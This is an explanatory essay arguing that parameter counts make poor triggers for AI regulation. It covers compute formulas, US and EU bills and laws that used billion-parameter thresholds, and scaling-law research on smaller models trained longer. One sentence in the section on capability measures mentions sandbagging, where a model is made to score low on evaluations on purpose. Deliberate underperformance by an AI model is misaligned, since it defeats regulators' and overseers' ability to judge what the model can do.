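# Why parameter-count thresholds fail as triggers for AI regulation

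## What a parameter count measures and what a regulatory trigger must do

A parameter-count threshold is a legal rule that attaches duties to an artificial intelligence model once it has a given number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that are set during training. Recital 98 of the EU AI Act mentions a billion parameters, and a 2023 US executive order mentions tens of billions. Such a rule is appealing because it is simple, since a model either has a billion parameters or it does not. Whether it separates dangerous models from harmless ones depends on what a parameter count measures and what a regulatory trigger must do.

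### A layer small enough to count

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as a large set of numeric values, the parameters, in a certain arrangement, the architecture. In a language model the arrangement is mostly a stack of layers, each of which takes some numbers in and passes other numbers on. Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

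output 1 = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b₁

output 2 = w₄x₁ + w₅x₂ + w₆x₃ + b₂

The x's are the data passing through the layer. The six w's (weights) and two b's (biases) belong to the layer, so it has eight parameters. If the first three weights are 0.5, −1 and 3, the first bias is 0.2 and the inputs are 1, 2 and 0, then the first output is 0.5 − 2 + 0 + 0.2 = −1.3. Training compares the model's final output with the right answer, shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

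Training normally doesn't change the number of parameters. The layer has eight before training, when their values are random, and eight afterwards. A model with 100 billion random parameters can do nothing useful, but it has the same parameter count as the trained model.

A layer with m inputs and n outputs has mn + n parameters, so a layer with 4,096 of each has about 16.8 million. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, according to the online primer *Parameters*, so a model with 7 billion parameters fills about 14 gigabytes. No individual parameter has a readable meaning. Each one amplifies or dampens its input in one small part of a very large computation, according to TechTarget's *AI parameters*.

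A language model's parameter count depends on whether it includes the embedding table, which the model uses first to turn each piece of text into a row of numbers. Those numbers are parameters too, and the table in one teaching example from the University of New Mexico holds 400 million of them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces part of a disagreement between two influential studies of model size to the fact that one left out the embedding parameters and the other counted all parameters. A model with 700 million parameters outside a table of that size would have 0.7 billion under the first convention and 1.1 billion under the second, so a statute with a threshold of one billion would have to specify which count applies.

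### Tokens and training compute

The parameter count measures a model's size. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. A processor's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second and at that rate completes 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

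A short formula connects the three quantities for language models:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain where the 6 comes from in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter, or 2N. A backward pass then computes how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

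The European Commission's 2025 guidelines contain a worked case, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. A language model has 3.8 billion parameters and trains on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is roughly what 400 A100s would do in a week at full speed. Real training runs take longer because they typically reach only 20% to 60% of that speed.

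The formula is rough because it leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the training texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. This gap of about 6% hardly matters for a legal threshold when models differ in compute by factors of ten or more.

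More importantly, N is only one of two factors in C, so halving the parameters and doubling the tokens leaves C unchanged. The Commission's second example is a language model with only 1 billion parameters whose training took 370,000 hours on H100 processors and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. (An H100 peaks near 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the figure implies about half of full speed, which is plausible.) This model is about a quarter the size of the first one but took nearly nine times the compute, so a rule based on size and a rule based on compute would rank the two in opposite orders.

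### Two imperfect measures of capability

Regulators worry about what a model can do, not about its size or compute. Researchers have two common ways to measure capability.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Loss is easy to compute and falls smoothly as training runs grow, but users care about how well a model performs tasks. Heim and Koessler note that lower loss usually brings better performance on tasks, with exceptions: on some tasks larger models did worse, and on others ability seemed to jump suddenly. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, since a nearly correct answer to a mathematics problem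 still counts as wrong.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. It reflects real use more closely than a parameter count does, but small changes in the wording of a prompt can change it considerably. A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since better prompting may bring it out. A developer can also deliberately make a model score low, a practice known as sandbagging.

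On both measures, parameters are only part of the story. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), loss follows a simple curve in the number of parameters alone, but only on the assumption of unlimited data. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits benchmark results with a formula of this shape:

−log(pass@k) = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ

Pass@k is the success rate when a model gets k attempts at each problem, and E, A, B, β and γ are constants that the researchers fit to data. Increasing N shrinks the parameter term but doesn't change the token term, so someone who knows N but not D can't calculate the score from the formula.

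A model's capability can also increase after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, usually without changing the parameter count. Developers can also use more inference compute, the operations a trained model performs to produce its answers. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian legislators that enough inference compute can make a model perform like one ten times its size.

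Other techniques also weaken the link. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while a sparse model, usually a "mixture of experts", uses only some of them, so its active count (the N in C = 6ND) is smaller than its total count. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits but doesn't change the number of parameters. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, and can give a small model much of a larger one's behaviour.

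### Why a law needs a trigger, and two ways it can go wrong

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why replacing a numerical threshold with a word such as "dangerous" or "frontier" fails. Nobody can enforce or obey a rule for a category of product without a trigger, meaning a test of whether a given product belongs to the category. If the category is vague, cautious companies do more than the law requires, others break it unintentionally, and courts spend their time on its scope.

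Numerical triggers are common in other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites US banking law, under which the Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. A bank with $249 billion can still be risky. Risk varies continuously, but a rule either applies or doesn't, so some error is unavoidable.

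A threshold can err in two ways. It can miss a capable model that falls below the line, so the duty doesn't apply to it, or it can needlessly catch a weak model above the line, where the duty brings no benefit. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, explains why both errors matter legally. A definition that misses cases it should include makes a law ineffective, while one that includes cases that don't need regulation violates proportionality, the principle in EU law that a measure may not go further than its aim requires.

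If the quantity behind a trigger ranks models roughly by capability, moving the threshold trades needlessly catching weak models against missing capable ones, and the legislator can look for a tolerable balance. If the ranking is bad, there may be no threshold that avoids both errors. Suppose a capable model has 30 billion parameters and a weak one has 80 billion. A threshold of 20 billion catches the weak model needlessly, one of 100 billion misses the capable model, and one of 50 billion does both. The forum commenter Bleys made this complaint about a proposed trigger, saying that many academic models with more than 80 billion parameters were far weaker than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama. Bleys named none of these models, so the comment illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

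The harm also depends on what the trigger sets off. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure can be good enough if it leads only to a light requirement, such as a notification or a closer look, while heavier duties should wait for better evidence. This is a fair defence of rough triggers in general, but it works better for models caught needlessly than for models missed, because a missed model never gets the closer look.

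### Five tests for a trigger

Schuett derives his requirements for legal definitions from European and American law. Heim and Koessler start from the features that make a metric useful to a regulator, and the California report adds practical points about measurement. Their lists overlap heavily, and five tests cover most of the common ground: a trigger should track the risk, be known early enough, be open to checking by an outsider, be hard to game and stay valid as technology changes. Heim and Koessler also published ratings of possible metrics, which they call a first pass. The ones that bear on the five tests are these:

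| Test | Number of parameters | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the risk | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Known before development | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outsiders can verify it | High | High | Medium |
| Hard to circumvent | Medium | High | Low to medium |
| How often it needs updating | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No single measure is best on every criterion. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a general trade-off in which the quantities regulators can measure reliably tend to be poor proxies for risk.

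The most important test of a regulatory trigger is whether it tracks risk, and parameter count does worst on this test. The count is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and each step loses information. Risk also depends on who uses a model and how well its targets can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler argue that if developers always split compute between model size and training tokens to minimize loss (compute-optimal training), compute already implies the count for a given architecture, so the count adds nothing. If developers depart from that split, they argue, the count no longer shows how much training a model had.

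A parameter count does well on timing. Developers fix the architecture before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply. The California report points out that a law can hardly require care over training data if the developer learns only after release that the law applied. Benchmark scores can't provide this early notice because there is nothing to test until a model exists.

The table's "High" rating for outside checking looks generous. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. With a closed model, the public has only the developer's word, and a regulator needs access to the model or its documents. Training compute might at least be checked with a third party, the company that rents out the processors. The California report warns of widespread non-compliance where companies alone decide whether a law covers them, and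 cites experience in New York. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that legal definitions should rest on features that an authority can observe or find in documents.

A parameter threshold is easier to game than a training-compute threshold. A developer who cuts training compute but keeps the same methods gets a worse model, which largely defeats the purpose of evading the threshold. Pruning, which removes the parameters that contribute least, can lower the parameter count without necessarily lowering capability. A developer can also build a smaller model from the start and train it on more tokens. Developers may do either without meaning to evade regulation, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

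The last test is durability, and no candidate passes it easily. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that a law must set some threshold and that any threshold will eventually become obsolete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) already treats the compute used for pre-training, the main training run, as an example of a proxy that went wrong. A trigger can become outdated because its number does, which a regulator with the power to change the number can fix. It can also become outdated because the quantity no longer means what it did when the legislature chose it, and then no new number helps. The California report therefore calls for a way to replace the metric altogether.

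## Laws and bills that counted parameters

Between 2023 and 2026, officials in the United States and the European Union wrote parameter counts into at least six legal texts. Five of them use one billion, but the number's legal effect differs. In two state bills, the count alone determined who had duties. In a presidential order and two bills in Congress, it was one condition in a longer definition, and in the EU AI Act it is evidence that a model is general-purpose. A legal text can show what its drafters wanted and what would follow from the number, but not that models above the number are riskier than models below it. None of the bills gives a reason for using one billion.

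### One billion parameters and nothing else

The earliest of these texts is Massachusetts Senate bill S.31, *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023), which covers generative models. Senator Barry Finegold filed it on January 20, 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. He told MassLive, in remarks carried by Governing, that government had failed to put proper guardrails on Facebook and that he wanted them for artificial intelligence.

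The bill covers any company operating a machine learning model that has at least one billion parameters and generates text or other output. There is no condition about training data, compute, number of users or risk. A company above the line would have had to:

- keep the model from being a tool of discrimination
- watermark its text or offer another way to identify it
- protect the data of people whose information trained the model
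- get consent before collecting or using personal data
- delete or de-identify data it no longer needed
- assess risks regularly

It would also have had to register with the state attorney general, who would keep a public list. A company whose model had 999 million parameters would have had none of these duties.

The bill placed these duties on a model's operator rather than its developer. Read literally, it would have required a small firm running a freely downloaded billion-parameter model on its own computer to register. If renting access to a closed model also counted as operating it, the customer might have had no way to find out its parameter count. Registrants had to state their model's capacity, the bill's term for its size, but companies that judged their models to be below the threshold had to file nothing, so the attorney general would have had no figures from the companies most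 likely to have miscounted.

The bill also defines a parameter very loosely, as "any variable or value used to control the operation or output" of the model. Besides weights and biases, this includes settings that a user chooses, such as the one that controls how random the model's answers are. A few dozen settings make no difference to a count in the billions, but the wording might also cover a large database that a small model consults while answering. The count would then no longer measure the model's size.

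Three months later, Rhode Island legislators introduced a near-copy, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Commercial Law* (2023), or H 6286, with the same threshold, definition of a parameter and six operating standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, sent the committee its objections in *Written Comments RI HB 6286* (2023). It argued that the attorney general would have almost unlimited discretion over the rules, that the consent duty would reach data unconnected to the model, such as data from a company's email service, and that watermarks are easy to get around. CCIA did not object to the billion-parameter threshold, but this is only weak evidence in the threshold's favour, since a trade group with large members has little reason to fight a threshold that all of them would exceed.

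Neither bill became law. *Bill Texts* (2023), from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists the Rhode Island bill as dead after the committee recommended further study on May 11, 2023, the date of CCIA's letter. A new draft, S.2539, replaced the Massachusetts bill on December 28, 2023, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023). Nobody ever had to comply with a rule that used the count alone, so there is no record of how such a rule works in practice.

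### One condition in a definition

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a bigger number in a weaker role. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which has five conditions. The model must:

- be trained on broad data
- generally use self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels
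- contain "at least tens of billions of parameters"
- be applicable across a wide range of contexts
- perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health

The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software weaknesses for cyberattacks. Because a model had to meet all five conditions, the definition excluded both a harmless model with 100 billion parameters and a dangerous one with 5 billion.

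"Tens of billions" has no clear lower bound. It could mean ten billion or more, or, if the plural is read strictly, at least twenty billion. A developer with a 12-billion-parameter model couldn't have told from the text whether the model met the threshold. *Legal Considerations* contrasts the whole definition, which depends on subjective judgements about a model, with a second definition in the same order that gives a number developers could check their models against.

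Little depended on the vague phrase, however, because the order's reporting duties used the second definition, a training-compute figure, until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. The first definition mattered more for research than for compliance. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, studied dual-use foundation models with freely available weights and found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting them. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

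In December 2023 Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced H.R. 6881, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (AGORA, 2023). The bill would have had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write rules on what companies must disclose about their training data and models. Its definition of a foundation model closely follows the order's five conditions, but it replaces the order's vague parameter count with an exact figure of 1,000,000,000, at most a tenth as large. It also applies the word "generally" to the count, where the order had applied it only to self-supervision. Under the bill, a foundation model "generally contains" at least a billion parameters, so a model with 900 million might still be one.

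The rules would have applied only to providers whose model met the definition and either had more than 30,000 monthly users or produced more than 100,000 outputs a month. The FTC could have updated those two figures, but only Congress could have changed the parameter count.

Copying the order's definition also caused a problem unrelated to size. The bill's findings are about copyright and inaccurate or biased answers, but the copied definition covers only models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security, economic or health risk. The bill would not have covered a popular model that infringed copyright but posed no such risk. LegiList's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) shows no action after the bill's referral to committee, so this gap had no practical effect.

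Beyer tried again on March 26, 2026, with Representatives Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, keeps the billion-parameter threshold and the word "generally", but moves the risk condition from the definition to a list of four alternative triggers for the duties. A provider is covered if its model performs well at risky tasks, has more than 10 million monthly users, has more than 10 million monthly downloads, or took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) said the bill aims to protect small deployers and researchers while getting transparency from the "highest-impact" models.

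The billion-parameter criterion has almost no effect on which models qualify. By the formula C = 6ND, a model with one billion parameters would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, roughly a thousand times the number the formula implies for Llama 3.1 405B. In practice, any model that meets the compute trigger will have far more than a billion parameters. The count can therefore matter only for a small model that qualifies through its users, its downloads or its performance at risky tasks, and even then the word "generally" allows the model to be included.

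The parameter count looks like a leftover from the earlier bill. So does part of the clause on updating thresholds, which still lets the FTC change a threshold for "monthly output instances" that the new text no longer contains. As in 2023, the clause doesn't let the FTC change the parameter count.

### Evidence that a model is general-purpose

The EU AI Act is the only one of these texts still in force. Its duties for general-purpose models depend on Article 3(63), which covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The article contains no number. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, refers readers to the recitals for guidance on what those words mean. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's provisions. Courts may use them to interpret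 an article, but they aren't binding in themselves.

Recital 98 of the EU AI Act (2024) states that the number of parameters can be one factor in determining whether a model is general. It adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should be considered general and competent at many tasks.

A model that fits this description is strongly presumed to be general-purpose, but a model with 800 million parameters may still qualify if it meets the article's definition. Recital 98 is the only one of the six texts that combines a model's size with the amount of its training data. This is an improvement, since training compute depends on both. But the recital gives a number only for size, so developers have to guess what "a large amount" of data means. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) later addressed this gap with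 an annex on the training compute of models with about a billion parameters.

Recital 98 also differs from the US order in that it concerns whether a model can do many things, not whether any of them is dangerous. For the Act's stricter category, models with systemic risk, parameter count is only one of the listed criteria.

### One tripwire among several

In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a federal authority that would license frontier AI development. The proposal would have covered any model that met one of several numerical criteria, including parameter count, training tokens, training cost and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The parameter threshold is uncertain. In the forum thread that announced the group, Bleys wrote of models above 80 billion parameters, while a reply from the Center mentioned a threshold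 of 70 billion.

Bleys called the parameter criterion "somewhat arbitrary and overly limiting" and preferred a test based on training cost alone, at around $10 million. Another commenter pointed out that the thresholds did not distinguish between sparse and dense models, so they would cover academic and corporate work far from the state of the art. The Center replied that it would consider excluding sparse models but wasn't sure this was worth the extra complexity and loopholes. It knew of about 40 models with more than 70 billion parameters.

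The Center answered the general complaint by saying that it needed a concrete legal definition of frontier AI and had never thought its numbers exactly identified the models capable of catastrophe. It argued that the authority had to cover a wide range of models because nobody can predict a model's abilities precisely before training, and that a fast-track exemption would release the clearly harmless ones. A critic in the thread replied that an agency with thousands of harmless models to approve would either become a nuisance to everyone or approve everything without looking. The critic's argument is stronger where parameters are concerned. The need for wide coverage justifies including some models unnecessarily, but it doesn't justify choosing a measure that ranks models badly when better ones are available.

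The Center soon moved away from the idea. It dropped the token criterion in the same thread, after commenters listed the many open models it would cover. According to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024), the group's April 2024 model bill separated its two lowest tiers by training compute. The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced that the 2025 version exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training.

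### Which mistakes each design allows

The same count can cause different errors depending on how a law combines it with other conditions:

| Text | Count | Model below the count | Model above the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S.31 and Rhode Island H 6286 | 1 billion | No duties | All duties |
| Executive Order 14110, first definition | "Tens of billions" | Outside the definition | Inside if it meets four other conditions |
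| H.R. 6881 and H.R. 8094 | "Generally" 1 billion | Usually outside the definition | Inside if it meets four other conditions; duties need a further trigger |
| EU AI Act, recital 98 | 1 billion | May still be general-purpose | Presumed general-purpose if trained on enough data |
| Center for AI Policy, 2023 | 70 or 80 billion | Needs a licence if it meets another criterion | Needs a licence |

When a law covers only models that meet every condition in its definition, adding a minimum parameter count can only exclude models, some of which may be dangerous. A drafter who uses the count this way should set it low, as Beyer's bills do. The executive order set it high, so a small model with the dangerous abilities on the order's list would have fallen outside the definition.

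If meeting any one criterion is enough for a law to cover a model, a parameter count can add models to the law's scope but cannot remove them. The threshold should therefore be high. A threshold of 70 or 80 billion parameters was high in 2023, although Bleys complained that even this caught weak models. When the count is the only test, as in the two state bills, no other condition can exclude a model that the count wrongly covers or include one that it wrongly misses.

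### The case for counting

The drafters had reasonable grounds for using parameter counts, which are simple to state, fixed before training and, in open-weight models, easy for anyone to check. *Legal Considerations* ranks training compute above parameters as a proxy for capability, but treats both as objective and verifiable and adds that a partly redundant second measure can still be a useful backup. That backup role is probably the best defence of the parameter count in H.R. 8094, which relies mainly on other figures. However, the bill exempts fully open-source models, whose parameters are among the easiest for outsiders to count.

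Some evidence also linked model size to capability. In its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the White House science office, the research organisation GovAI describes more compute, data and parameters as a predictable route to more capable models. This supports a parameter threshold only if all three grow together. GovAI itself recommended that developers report training runs above a certain threshold, rather than models above a certain size.

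The link between size and ability is strongest within a single family of models, which a developer trains at different sizes on the same text with the same methods. In the formula for pass@k, the token term is then the same for every model in the family, and only the parameter term A/N^β varies. If β were 0.3, each tenfold increase in N would halve that term, so a model with 10 billion parameters would do better than one with 1 billion, and one with 100 billion would do better still. A legislator could set a parameter threshold anywhere in such a family, and the models above it would always be stronger than those below.

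But a law applies to every developer's models, and developers train on different amounts of text. None of the six texts restricts the comparison to models with the same training. Only recital 98 pairs the parameter count with an amount of training data, and it describes that amount vaguely. Beyer's two bills mention the size of the training data only as something for companies to disclose.

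## Theory and training runs: smaller models trained for longer

Until 2022, parameter count was a fair guide to how much training a language model had received, because developers trained most large models on about the same amount of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and each had trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Developers were following *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which advised them to use additional compute mainly to make models larger. It recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text.

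### The Chinchilla study

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) tested this advice by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving smaller models more tokens so that 6ND stayed the same. For each budget, final loss plotted against model size formed a U-shaped curve, whose lowest point marks the compute-optimal size. Smaller models had too few parameters to make good use of their text, and larger models had too little text for their parameters.

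As the compute budget grew, the best model size and the best number of training tokens grew at about the same rate. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, which meant 20 billion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 1.5 trillion for one with 67 billion. Gopher had been trained on about one token per parameter.

DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of language tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

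This is only one pair of large models, and besides size and training text, DeepMind also changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) and the way it split text into tokens. The gap appears in almost every subject, so these changes probably explain little of it. A threshold anywhere between 70 and 280 billion parameters, including the 80 billion that Bleys attributed to the Center for AI Policy, would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one.

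### How far text can replace parameters

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens as before. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, since text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on limited text. Because the two penalties are added together, a developer can make up for the larger penalty of a smaller model by training it on more text.

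The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original runs by reading the position and colour of the dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's other two methods had given about 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, as a lead author of the 2022 study later confirmed, and the paper had also rounded its exponents too coarsely. The corrected formula is:

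L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives:

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

A model with 20 billion parameters has a size penalty of 0.1260. To reach the same loss, it needs a text penalty of no more than 0.0307, which takes 16.2 trillion tokens:

1.8172 + 0.1260 + 0.0307 = 1.9739

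The smaller model trains on about 810 tokens per parameter. By the formula C = 6ND, its training takes 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 3.3 times the 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP of the larger one. A threshold of 50 billion parameters would cover only the larger model, even though the two have the same predicted loss and the smaller one used more compute.

More training text can make up for a smaller model size only up to a point, because the size penalty remains even with unlimited text. For a model with 10.7 billion parameters, that penalty is 0.1567, which equals the sum of the 70-billion-parameter model's two penalties. A model with fewer than 10.7 billion parameters therefore can't match the 70-billion-parameter model, however much text it is trained on.

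These numbers are uncertain. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) put the highest ratio among DeepMind's recovered runs at 341 tokens per parameter, so a model with 810 lies well outside the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula predicts the loss of large runs poorly when fitted to small ones, and that its errors grow as the gap in compute widens.

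Newer fits are less favourable to the small model. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the same formula to the 217 DeepMind runs below 10²¹ FLOP. *Skaling* (2026) changes the formula so that the two penalties interact instead of adding up. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, fitted a formula of this kind to their own runs and found that adding the penalties instead made the error about three times larger. In their version, whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, largely determines the loss.

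Putting the 70-billion-parameter model into each of the four fits gives the following results:

| Constants | Tokens a 20-billion model needs to match it | Tokens a 30-billion model needs | Size below which no model can match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 5.3 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 3.9 billion |
| Corrected, 2024 | 16.2 trillion | 5.0 trillion | 10.7 billion |
| Refit to the smaller DeepMind runs, 2026 | Cannot match | 24 trillion | 23 billion |
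| Interacting penalties, 2026 | Cannot match | About 13 trillion | About 21 billion |

The last row extrapolates a formula from models with at most 271 million parameters to one with 70 billion, so it deserves little weight on its own. Still, the 20-billion example is clearly near the limit of what is possible. Two of the four fits rule it out, while all four allow the 30-billion example. A regulator who relies on model size can therefore be misled by a factor of at least two, and perhaps by much more.

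In all four fits, a model must have a minimum number of parameters to reach a given level of performance, however much text it is trained on. This is the best theoretical argument for a low parameter threshold. With the corrected constants, a one-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text could at most match a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A legislator who considered that larger model harmless could exempt all models under a billion parameters, regardless of how long they were trained. But the constants describe DeepMind's text and methods of 2022. Better text or a better optimizer would change them, and a model of the same size could then be stronger.

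### Why developers over-train

Compute-optimal training does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which matters a great deal to developers. A dense model uses about 2N operations per token, so one with 20 billion parameters uses 10¹¹ fewer operations than one with 70 billion for every token it processes or generates. In the example above, training the smaller model takes an extra 1.36 × 10²⁴ operations, which these savings offset after about 14 trillion tokens of use.

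Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this trade-off into an optimization problem. They fixed the loss a developer wants and then looked for the size and amount of text that minimize training and running costs together:

total compute = 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens in use)

A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens, would use the least total compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. This cuts total compute by 28%. The savings in money can be larger, because processors run far below their peak speed when a model generates text one token at a time. For Chinchilla's quality and 2 trillion tokens of use, the compute-optimal model takes only 1.3% more operations than the model that needs the fewest, but it costs 36% more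 than the cheapest one.

Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants, which make extra text look more effective than the corrected ones do, so these savings are probably too high. The direction is not in doubt, though, and developers have gone much further than the calculation recommends:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
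| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8 billion | about 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| SozKZ-600M (2026) | 0.6 billion | 9 billion | 15 |

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists six dense models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The table uses the 36 trillion tokens commonly given for the whole family. If each model was trained on that many, the largest dense model had about 1,100 tokens per parameter and the smallest had 60,000.

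SozKZ-600M, which *SozKZ* (2026) describes as a small model for Kazakh, is an exception because little Kazakh text was available. Huang and colleagues checked 257 base models (models before any fine-tuning) whose developers had published both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. The median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters was trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter. The median was about 6,800 for models below a billion parameters and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion.

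The ratio falls with size partly because developers often train every model in a family on the same text, as Meta did with Llama 2 and Llama 3. Parameter count still ranks models by training compute within such a family, but not across generations. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B are almost the same size, but Qwen3-8B took about 20 times as much training compute as Llama 2 7B, as estimated by C = 6ND. A parameter threshold set in 2023 would treat all three alike.

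### What the longer training runs found

Before 2024 there was little public evidence on how models behave at such ratios. One hypothesis was that a model smaller than about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match a compute-optimal one, however much text it was trained on. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, ranging from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. As the amount of text grew, loss kept falling in every series, and the average score over a large set of benchmarks kept rising.

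A loss curve that is still falling doesn't disprove a minimum model size, because the formula also predicts that loss keeps falling, by smaller and smaller amounts, as text is added. Only the 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones stopped at 1,000 or earlier. When the researchers fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much extra text helped at higher ratios.

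In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could predict the results of over-training. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. From small runs, they predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%. That model took 300 times as much compute as those small runs combined. Over-training therefore follows a regular pattern, but predicting its results requires knowing both the compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters.

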